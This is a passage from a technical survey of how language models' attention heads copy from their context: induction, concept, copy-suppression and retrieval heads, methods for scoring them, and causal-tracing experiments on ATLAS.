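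Few heads meet the definition. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found seven among the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which tested attention alone, found 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with a separate module for copying had four, yet copied random sequences better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies.

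### When the question and passage use different words

Suppose a passage reads "Sweden has its government in Stockholm", and the model must then complete "The capital of Sweden is". The two sentences share a topic but no sequence of words. An induction head that matches single tokens can't copy the answer, because the current token, "is", does not occur in the passage. "Sweden" does occur there, but the token after it is "has". The head would promote "Stockholm" only if the current token were "in".

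If the passage were instead "The capital of Italy is Milan", the same head would promote "Milan", because "is" comes before a city in the passage. Literal matching therefore misses a relevant passage and copies from an irrelevant one. Requiring a longer match, such as "Sweden is", would rule out the passage about Italy but also most rewordings of the right answer.

Heads in trained models rely on more than the preceding words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and compared the occurrence they chose with the one chosen by a fixed rule. Where the two differed and the heads were right, the heads' choice usually shared no preceding token with the current text, and it was usually not the most recent occurrence. This shows that the heads can select flexibly among earlier occurrences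 of the current token, but the Stockholm passage has no earlier "is" to select.

To copy "Stockholm" from that passage, a head has to match a richer description at the final position with one at "Stockholm". Earlier layers can collect "capital" and "Sweden" at the final position, so that the query there represents Sweden's capital. They can also add information about Sweden's government at "Stockholm", because the words about the government come before it.

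Word order can prevent this in a decoder-only model. In the false passage "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden", the state at "Milan" cannot reflect the claim about Sweden because that claim comes later. A head at "Sweden" could instead collect "Milan", and a head in a later layer could copy it from there.

Researchers have begun to identify what makes a query match a key. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention scores through pairs of features rather than pairs of tokens, where a feature is a property that the model represents at a position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into interpretable parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning.

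Kukreja and colleagues measured this kind of matching in heads they had selected for attending to the answer in a helpful passage. The heads gave between 19% and 27% of their attention to a correct answer within a matching statement and about 1% to unrelated filler. However, a word of the expected type also attracted strong attention without such a statement. For a question about a capital, the word could be "Madrid" in a sentence that doesn't mention capitals. The attention of these heads therefore distinguishes plausible answers from filler, but doesn't reliably show whether the passage answers the question. Other heads can copy without any matching cue.

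### Heads that copy meaning

The OV circuit can also work with something more abstract than a token. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attended to the corresponding word in an earlier English, French or German sentence and helped produce the translation. The head also passed their test for an induction head, although its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. They suggested that the same heads might copy both tokens and meanings.

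Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that the heads that copy single tokens are largely different from the heads that copy whole words. They distinguished the two kinds using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". At the last random token of the second run, a head that copies one token at a time should promote "w". A head that copies the whole word should already help to predict "ax", the token after "w".

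They recorded each head's output at that random token and inserted it into a run with a different first half. The head's concept copying score is its indirect effect on the probability of the word's second token, averaged over 1,024 words and names.

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the next token. Across four models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters, the two scores did not correlate, and few heads ranked high on both. Token heads and concept heads also attended to different positions. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept heads to its last, "ane". In retrieval experiments, blocking only the first token of a long name may therefore leave one way of copying it intact.

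Feucht and colleagues then removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense. It could still copy lists of English words after losing either group, because the other group could do that task alone.

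With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped a phrase. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a program loop in a shorter, equivalent form.

The information that concept heads carry does not seem to be specific to one language. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Inserting the outputs of another group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but preserved the meaning.

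The division between token heads and concept heads isn't complete. Some heads attend to both the next token and the end of the next word. The results for removing token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words. Still, concept heads can promote a token that does not occur in any of the passages, so a test that looks only for exact tokens from the passages will underestimate how much a model takes from them.

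### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads do the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies one in GPT-2 small, L10H7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

The weights show both parts of this behaviour. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most. Its QK circuit compares the model's current prediction with the tokens already in the text. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token gives that same token the highest attention score. An induction head, by contrast, matches the current token with the token before the one it copies.

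To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, relative to a baseline that replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs of them in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

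Suppression makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Milan" and a suppression head subtracts 1 in response. If we remove the copying head, the suppression stops too, so the logit falls by only 2 and we underestimate the copying head's effect. When the researchers removed three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small in the earlier task about who receives a drink, the model partly compensated. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

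The suppression head L10H7 responds to a token that the model already predicts and that occurs in the text, whether or not the passage answers the question. It could suppress a correct answer from a good passage as well as a wrong one, so it does not directly check relevance to block copying from unsuitable passages. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head acts in different contexts, so relevance could still affect it indirectly.

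Sun and colleagues examined answers in which Llama-2-7B-chat departed from the passages it had received. In 77.5% of cases, its attention heads had attended to the right part of the text, so the model apparently lost the information afterwards. They conjecture that suppression heads may be responsible, which would mean that suppression does harm when passages are accurate.

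## Heads that copy answers from long passages

A model answering from retrieved text may have to find a few words among tens of thousands. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) traced much of this ability to a small share of the attention heads, which they named retrieval heads. Much of the later research on copying from long text either uses their method or tries to correct it.

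### The needle test and the retrieval score

The method builds on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The experimenter hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects, the haystack, and asks a question that can be answered only from the needle. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the needle is a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question is about the best thing to do in San Francisco. They checked by hand that the models could not answer from parametric knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

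While the model writes its answer, the experimenter finds the position that each head attends to most. The head has copied a token if that position lies inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is generating. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens that the head copied}}{\text{all tokens in the needle}}$$

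Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats the phrase correctly. One head might behave as follows:

| Token generated | Where the head attends most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| "eat" | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| "a" | "a" elsewhere in the haystack | No |
| "sandwich" | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| "in" | The first token of the input | No |
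| "Dolores" | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| "Park" | "Dolores" in the needle | No |

The head copied three of the six tokens, so its score on this test is 0.5. If it scored 0.1 and 0 on two other tests, its average would be 0.2. Wu and colleagues averaged over about 600 tests per model, using three sets of needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten places to hide the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

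An induction head can also score well by this definition. Once the model has generated "eat", such a head attends to the next token in the needle, "a", which counts as a copy. It could score up to 5/6 in this example just by continuing the phrase. Only the first token, "eat", requires a link between the question and the needle, and even that link may be mostly word matching, because the question about San Francisco repeats words from the full needle sentence.

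### How many heads qualify

Wu and colleagues tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, including the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B. The others had 6 to 34 billion parameters. In each model, 45% to 73% of the heads never copied from the needle, about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5.

Further training changes little about which heads copy answers. Head scores in a base model and its chat-tuned or long-context version had correlations above 0.8, while those in models from different families had correlations below 0.1. The low correlations are expected because the comparison matches heads by layer and number, and heads in the same position in different families have no particular relation to each other.

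In the version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context, 12 retrieval heads each copied at least one token in every test, as did 36 in Yi-6B-200K. The other retrieval heads copied only in some texts, or copied only certain parts of the needle, such as the food or the place.

### What happens without them

Wu and colleagues then masked heads, removing them from the computation. The long-context Llama model scored 63.6 on the needle test with the top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of the total, brought scores below 50 in the models they tested.

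The models still wrote fluent text. With the strongest heads removed, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As more heads were removed, it made up answers such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When this happened, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input, where heads often put attention they do not use elsewhere.

The researchers also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU). On GSM8K and MMLU, the model either answered directly or first wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought). The news scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

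| Task | Nothing masked | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct answer | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The news questions give the clearest result, because masking random heads had almost no effect there. Masking either retrieval heads or random heads hurt chain-of-thought reasoning, so part of that loss is general damage. The rest fits the errors Wu and colleagues found in the answers. Without its retrieval heads, the model got prices and quantities from the problem wrong and then calculated with the wrong numbers.

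Accuracy on direct answers to MMLU hardly changed, which supports the view that these heads matter little when an answer comes from parametric knowledge. Accuracy on direct answers to GSM8K did not change either, but it was only about 2% to begin with, so it could hardly have fallen. The same problem affects MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, where the chain-of-thought score fell by about two points from only 11.4.

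### Different heads for different tokens

An average over 600 tests doesn't show what happens at a single token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same two conditions to each generated token separately, in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 copied at at least one step. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive steps, 28% copied at both, which is only about six heads if 13 copy at each step.

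To test whether the changing set of heads matters, they ran the model once for each token, noted which heads copied, and ran it again with those heads masked. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of top-ranked heads from a fixed list. When they masked 20 heads chosen for the current token, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Usually about four to seven heads from the fixed top 20 began to copy in their place, but this was not enough to restore the correct answer.

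The comparison favours the heads chosen token by token over the fixed list, because the experimenters first saw which token the model was about to produce and then removed exactly the heads that attended to it. Still, the result means that a head with a low average score can matter a great deal for a particular word, and that masking the top 20 or 50 heads does not remove all copying.

Lin and colleagues also found that the model's final hidden state at one token predicts which heads will copy at later tokens. The strongest correlation was 0.97 for the same step and 0.92 two steps later. They interpret this as internal planning, but the correlation doesn't show that the state directs the heads, and it could have a simpler explanation. At the same step, the final state already contains the results of the heads it predicts. At later steps, the model is reciting a fixed sentence, so the next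 two words are easy to predict from the current one.

In a more practical test, five heads were used to select which parts of a long context the model could see while answering questions from HotpotQA, another dataset whose questions require several facts. Llama-3.1-8B matched the reference answer on 45.6% of questions when a probe picked the heads at each step, and on 39.8% with a fixed set of heads. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed set, at 42.8%, than with the probe, at 38.4%.

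### How the heads form and read across long distances

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted the retrieval heads in 45 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from across its training. The number stayed near 100 until the model had been trained on about two trillion tokens, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. The data or learning-rate schedule of this single training run may have caused the jump. The counts also depend on the measurement method. Bayram's comparison of finished models found only 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B.

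That comparison concerned rotary position encoding (RoPE), which nearly all open models use to represent word order. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key vector. At position *p*, pair *i* turns by the angle

$$p \times \theta^{-2i/d}$$

where *d* is the size of the head and θ is a base that the designers choose. When a head compares a query with a key, only the distance between the two positions affects the result. With θ = 500,000 and *d* = 128, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest by about 0.01 radians over 4,096 tokens. The slow pairs can therefore compare what two positions contain almost regardless of how far apart they are.

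Designers raise the base θ to extend a model's context. Bayram found no sign that this prevents retrieval heads from forming. Llama-2-7B had 42 retrieval heads with a base of 10,000, Llama-3.1-8B had 47 with 500,000, and Qwen2.5-7B had 59 with one million. The models also differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from these counts that a higher base helps.

The slow pairs were essential, as Chiang and Yogatama had reported in 2025. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest-turning of the 128 dimensions in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, accuracy at repeating a random five-character code fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Zeroing 16 slow dimensions lowered accuracy to 88.5%, and the same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect.

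Bayram used a simplified version of the retrieval score that checks only whether a head attends most to the needle when the answer begins. In Qwen2.5-7B, the heads selected by this score and by a stricter copying score overlapped by only 22%. Zeroing the slow dimensions damaged retrieval with either set of heads, so that finding is more reliable than the identification of any particular head.

### Training a model against a copy without retrieval heads

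Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. They made a copy of the model, set the output of the copy's retrieval heads to zero, and had both versions answer the same ordinary chat requests. They then trained the original model to favour its own answers over the copy's, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

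Ma and Okazaki trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer an intact model's answers to those of a copy without its retrieval heads. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, its average score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Its score for writing text with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16. When they repeated the training with a copy that lacked the same number of other heads, the average reached 47.19. Roughly 1.5 points of the gain therefore depended on choosing retrieval heads, and the rest came from preferring an intact model's answers to those of a damaged one.

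The method helped less with retrieval-augmented question answering. The score on that part of the benchmark rose from 58.58 to 59.71, but training against a smaller model's answers raised it to 60.83. In Qwen3-8B, the average score at 128,000 tokens rose from 44.73 to 45.62, a slightly smaller gain than with randomly chosen heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute such differences to how concentrated retrieval is, since models that copy with fewer heads gained more. Because the training compares complete answers, a higher score does not show that the retrieval heads became stronger.

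### Answers that do not repeat the passage

The retrieval score doesn't count cases where a head reads one word and helps produce another. This is its main weakness, since models often paraphrase the passage when they answer. In a few examples from Wu and colleagues, masking 100 retrieval heads also ruined a paraphrase, so some of the heads they found do more than copy literally. But a head that never copies literally would not appear on their list.

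Translation is a simple case. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, put the needle in one language, usually English, and had the model answer in another. They counted a copy when a head attended most to the source word that corresponds to the translated token. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. Another language model matched the translated tokens to source words, with 67% precision and 89% recall against human judgments, so the scores contain some errors.

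Retrieval-transition heads mostly differ from retrieval heads, which copy within a language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 heads of each type had two in common for English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The strongest retrieval-transition heads were in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last three.

Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on tasks in a single language. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by an average of 37.3 points without the retrieval-transition heads and 19.5 points without the ordinary retrieval heads. In some languages, masking the ordinary retrieval heads did more harm. On difficult multiple-choice questions in Chinese, for example, accuracy fell from 31.4% to 24.8% without retrieval-transition heads and to 20.7% without retrieval heads. Since none of these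 tasks required translation, the heads may carry meaning in general, as the concept heads of Feucht and colleagues do. But Patel and colleagues also saw less coherent language after masking them, so some of the loss may have little to do with retrieval.

### Scoring what a head writes

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) measures what each head writes instead of comparing tokens. Suppose a passage says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in Paris. The state at "Tower" can contain information about Yuki, because her name came earlier in the sentence. A head could therefore attend to "Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". The retrieval score would count this as a failure to copy because the two tokens differ.

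Their method, LOCOS, starts from direct logit attribution and splits it by the position that the head reads. The contribution of position *j* to the answer's logit is

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u_{\text{answer}}$$

A head's contribution to an answer is its attention to a position multiplied by how much the content it reads there raises the answer's logit. In one illustration, a head gives the Eiffel Tower 30% of its attention but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so its contribution is about zero. Another head gives it only 8% but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". Ranking heads by attention would put the first head above the second.

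A head might also raise the answer's logit wherever it reads, perhaps because the answer is a common word. LOCOS corrects for this by subtracting the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the length of the needle:

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the needle and *N* the number of positions the head can read. If the needle has 10 tokens and contributes 1.3, while 1,000 other tokens together contribute 2, the score is 1.3 − (10/1,000) × 2 = 1.28. The final score is the average over all answer tokens in the trials the model answered well enough.

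Gema and colleagues calculated the scores on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share meaning but few words, and then ablated the top heads on 800 other NoLiMa trials. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 before any ablation, were:

| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
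|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention alone, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Retrieval score on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In this model, about half of LOCOS's advantage over the ordinary retrieval score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and half from measuring the head's output. Ablating the heads chosen by LOCOS brought the score close to zero in five of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Measuring the output did not always help. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads chosen by LOCOS.

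Removing heads chosen because they raise the answer's logit will naturally lower that logit, so the result could be circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer but draw on the rest of the text. This had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing the top LOCOS heads also left the models' performance on simple arithmetic and well-known facts, such as the country a city belongs to, near its usual level. The top LOCOS heads are therefore specific to using the context, or at least not needed for every kind of answer.

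Literal and non-literal retrieval overlap considerably. Ablating the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, although less than on NoLiMa. On MuSiQue, removing 50 of these heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 8%. In the Gemma and OLMo models, removing heads chosen by the ordinary retrieval score reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than removing the LOCOS heads did. MuSiQue may depend on both literal and non-literal retrieval.

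LOCOS measures only the direct route from a head to the logits. Activation patching also includes indirect routes, and its top ten heads shared only two with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The ablations therefore support the importance of the LOCOS heads as a group, but are weak evidence for the importance of each one. LOCOS also subtracts what a head contributes from outside the passage marked as the needle, which could be a problem in retrieval-augmented generation. If several passages concern the same subject, a head that draws on all of them will get a low score.

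### Finding the sentence and the heads together

The methods so far require the experimenter to know where the answer is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead find the sentence that an answer depends on, and then look for the components that respond to it. Their method, ARC-JSD, works on ordinary generated answers, which may paraphrase the text or combine several parts of it:

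1. The model writes an answer with the full context.
2. The experimenter removes one sentence, runs the model on the same answer again, and records its probabilities at every token.
3. The experimenter measures how far these probabilities differ from the original ones and adds up the differences over the whole answer.
4. After doing this for every sentence, the experimenter selects the one whose removal made the largest difference.

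The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with the average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Suppose the full context gives "Stockholm" a probability of 90% and "Milan" 10%. If removing a sentence changes this to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.10. If removing another sentence changes it to 88% and 12%, the divergence is only about 0.0005.

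Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD with four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma2 families on three sets of questions. It identified the right sentence in 61% to 84% of cases, compared with 52% to 78% for ContextCite. ContextCite, an earlier method, removes random groups of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. It needed 256 runs per answer, whereas ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence and one for the full context. Even for MuSiQue, where the context averages 94 sentences, ARC-JSD needs fewer than half as many runs as ContextCite.

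Removing one sentence at a time can miss a fact that appears in more than one sentence, just as ablating one head can miss redundant heads. Search systems often return several passages with the same fact.

To find the components, Li and colleagues compare the full context with the same context without its top sentence. They apply the logit lens to the output of each head and MLP and calculate the same divergence. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the heads with the largest divergence were mostly in the higher layers. The ranking shows which outputs change when the sentence is removed, but it can't distinguish a head that copies the answer from one that responds to the presence of useful text, because removing the sentence removes both.

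### What makes a head fetch an answer

Retrieval heads copy the words of an answer from a passage to the output, but this does not explain why a head attends to that passage rather than another. The standard needle-in-a-haystack test gives little information about this, because the text around the needle is about other subjects. A head could find the needle by matching it with the question, or partly because the needle stands out.

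Retrieval heads can also be active when the model is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that when an intact model extracted the wrong text, its retrieval heads were attending to the wrong part of the haystack. Activity in these heads therefore indicates that the model is copying, but not that the passage is relevant. This finding does not show whether retrieval heads overlap with what Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, which read irrelevant text and reduce support for the correct answer. Other researchers select heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the useful parts of a context. *DySCO* (2026), a method that adjusts attention while a model generates text, relies on such "query-focused" retrieval heads.

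In their ablation, Gema and colleagues replaced only each head's query with an average query recorded on other trials. This stopped retrieval, so the heads depend on information that earlier layers put into the query at the current position.

That information could describe what to look for, such as "the capital of Sweden". In that case, the head would attend to the closest match even if no passage contained the answer. The query could also reflect an earlier judgment that a passage is worth using, which would make it part of a relevance check. Path patching into the query of a retrieval head, as in the earlier example of a copying head, could distinguish these two possibilities.

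## Relevance and copying in ATLAS, a model trained with a retriever

Farahani and Johansson hypothesize, based on two experiments with ATLAS, that a model evaluates a passage's relevance before copying from it. In their account, the early layers use the passage's subject and relation words (such as "Sweden" and "capital") to determine whether the passage is relevant to the question. If it is, later layers copy the candidate answer; otherwise, the model answers from parametric knowledge. They studied only ATLAS's generator, using a version further trained on Natural Questions, and gave it one passage at a time.

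### Six passages for one question

The paper introduces the problem with six passages for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" The last column shows the probability of ATLAS's answer.

| Passage | Names Sweden | Mentions a capital | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden. | Yes | Yes | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden. | Yes | Yes | Milan | 0.95 |
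| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Yes | No | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | No | Yes | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became well-known since 1634. | No | No | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | No | Yes | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The two passages about Milan being well-known differ only in the words "in Sweden", which raise the log ratio *Y* of "Milan" to "Stockholm" by at least 4.6. With these words, "Milan" has a probability of 0.98, which leaves at most 0.02 for "Stockholm", so *Y* is at least 3.9. Without them, "Stockholm" has a probability of 0.67 and "Milan" at most 0.33, so *Y* is at most −0.7.

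Pure competition would not produce such a change, because both passages contain "Milan", and a mention of Sweden should, if anything, make "Stockholm" easier to recall. So the support that "Milan" gets from the passage must depend on the words around the name.

The dependence looks shallow, however. A passage that says nothing about capitals makes ATLAS at least as likely to answer "Milan" as one that calls Milan the capital of Sweden. The simple rule of copying the city if the passage contains the word "Sweden" reproduces all six answers. ATLAS may have learned a similar rule in training, where a retrieved passage that names the subject of the question often contains the answer.

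Six passages for a single question are weak evidence for any rule. "Milan has been the capital since 1634" is also a borderline case, because someone who had just asked about Sweden could reasonably take it as an answer. The model gave "Stockholm" a probability of only 0.51 there, and "Milan" may have had almost all of the rest. If so, the memorised answer was only slightly more probable than the copied one, and the model did not block copying.

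### The questions and passages

The main experiments use questions from PopQA and PrincetonEntityQuestions (PEQ), two datasets with more than 10,000 questions each. Each question is based on a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Iran, capital and Tehran. Retrieved documents vary in how clearly they state a fact, so Farahani and Johansson instead wrote passages from templates, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]."

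They kept a question only if ATLAS answered it correctly both with its passage and without any passage. This left 1,246 questions on 27 relations. Eight relations, most of them about places, have 101 questions each and make up about two-thirds of the total. The relation "father" has three questions.

The filter ensures that the model has a memorised answer that could compete with the passage. But it also removes the obscure questions, where the two hypotheses differ most. When a fact is well known, a correct answer after a bad passage could mean either that a check worked or that the memory was strong.

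### Experiment 1: a different answer in the passage

In the first experiment, ATLAS answers "What is the capital of Iran?" once with a passage that names Tehran and once with the same passage naming Rome. The false answer always comes from another question on the same relation. The total effect is the change between the two runs in *Y*, here the log of P(Rome)/P(Tehran).

Farahani and Johansson call a case parametric if ATLAS still gives the true answer after the swap, and non-parametric otherwise. The total effect differed between the two groups (p = 0.00016), with a Cohen's *d* of 0.99, meaning that their averages were about one standard deviation apart. The distribution of the effect over all questions looked much like that of the non-parametric group, and the researchers conclude that ATLAS relies on the passage more than on its memory when both contain an answer.

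The groups differ partly because of how they are defined. A case counts as non-parametric because the model stopped giving the true answer after the swap, and *Y* is usually high in these cases. If the test was a standard t-test, this effect size and p-value imply that the smaller group had only about 15 cases. ATLAS would then have kept to its memorised answer very rarely, which supports the paper's conclusion about how readily it copies.

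The total effect also combines the support that the swap adds for "Rome" with the support it removes for "Tehran". Suppose *Y* is −4 without a passage, −8 with the Tehran passage and 2 with the Rome passage. The total effect is 10, but 4 of these points come from removing the Tehran passage. A run without a passage would separate the two changes.

To trace where the effect arises, the researchers inserted internal values from the run with "Rome" into the run with "Tehran". For MLPs and attention, they inserted values from six consecutive layers at a time. They sorted the token positions into 11 groups, including the question, the first, middle and last tokens of the subject and of the object, and the words in between. They then averaged the results over the questions. The object tokens had by far the largest indirect effects. The effects at subject and relation tokens were close to zero,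 which the researchers interpret as the model evaluating relevance at those positions before it copies the object.

The near-zero effects at "Iran" and "the capital of" don't support this interpretation. Swapping only the answer leaves both passages on topic, so these effects would be close to zero whether or not the model checks relevance.

### Experiment 2: noise on the subject or the relation

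The second experiment tests this more directly. Both runs use the false passage, "The capital of Iran is Rome." In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the embeddings of either the subject, "Iran", or the relation words, which they define as everything in the passage except the subject and the object. The total effect is how much further *Y* moves towards "Rome" when these words are intact. If ATLAS copies "Rome" only because the passage matches the question, noise on these words should reduce copying.

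The effects of subject and relation words were almost the same size. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0036), but Cohen's *d* was only −0.069, which would mean an overlap of about 97% between two normal distributions with equal spread. Farahani and Johansson suggest that the subject may matter slightly more because its effects were more spread out. But a wider spread only shows that the effect varies more from question to question, not that it is larger on average.

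This near-equality is hard to reconcile with the passages about Milan, where the word "Sweden" was enough for copying, even without "capital". The Sweden example may be unusual, or the noise may do more than remove information about the relation. In the template "According to records, [subject] was born in [object]", the relation makes up most of the sentence, so noise on the relation damages many more tokens than noise on a one-word subject.

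Noise on the subject could also reduce copying for reasons unrelated to relevance. The model no longer receives a normal sentence, its attention may be disturbed throughout the passage, and it may stop treating "Rome" as the object of a statement. One control would be to add equally strong noise to the same number of tokens unrelated to the match. Another would be to replace "Iran" with "Italy" and leave the rest of the sentence intact. The last passage in the table about Milan has this kind of replacement, but it shows only the final answer, not which layers are involved.

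In the early layers, the traces show effects at the subject and relation tokens, while effects at the object tokens are still low. In the middle and later layers, the effects shift towards the object tokens. Farahani and Johansson take this order as evidence that the model first evaluates relevance and then extracts the answer.

The method itself partly explains this order. Restoring the state at "Iran" in the first layer removes the noise from that token, so it should bring back some of the copying whatever the model uses the word for. By later layers, attention has spread information about Iran to other positions, so restoring those positions begins to help. The same order would appear for any word in the passage that influences the answer.

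The later effect at the object tokens is more informative because the noise never touches the embedding of "Rome". If restoring the state at "Rome" brings back copying, that state must normally contain information from the surrounding words, and the decoder must be sensitive to it. The encoder also reads the question, so the state at "Rome" could also reflect a match between question and passage.

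This pattern is more consistent with a soft check than with a separate evaluation that permits or blocks copying. The encoder could represent "Rome" as the capital of Iran, and the decoder's attention could then favour the position that best matches the question. The noise would weaken that match and so reduce copying. A component that evaluates the whole passage could also produce these traces, but they can be explained without one.

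### Separating MLPs from attention

Restoring a hidden state changes the input to everything after it, so the basic trace does not show whether MLPs or attention carry the effect onwards. Farahani and Johansson borrowed a further test from Meng and colleagues to separate them. To test the MLPs, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran ATLAS on the corrupted input and stored the output of every MLP.
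2. They restored a hidden state from the clean run.
3. They held the MLPs at their stored outputs, so that the MLPs could not respond to the restored state.

If restoring a state normally raises *Y* by 2 points but by only 0.5 with the MLPs held fixed, then 1.5 points depend on the MLPs. They tested attention in the same way. The two shares may not add up to the whole effect, because an MLP may respond to information that attention has just brought in.

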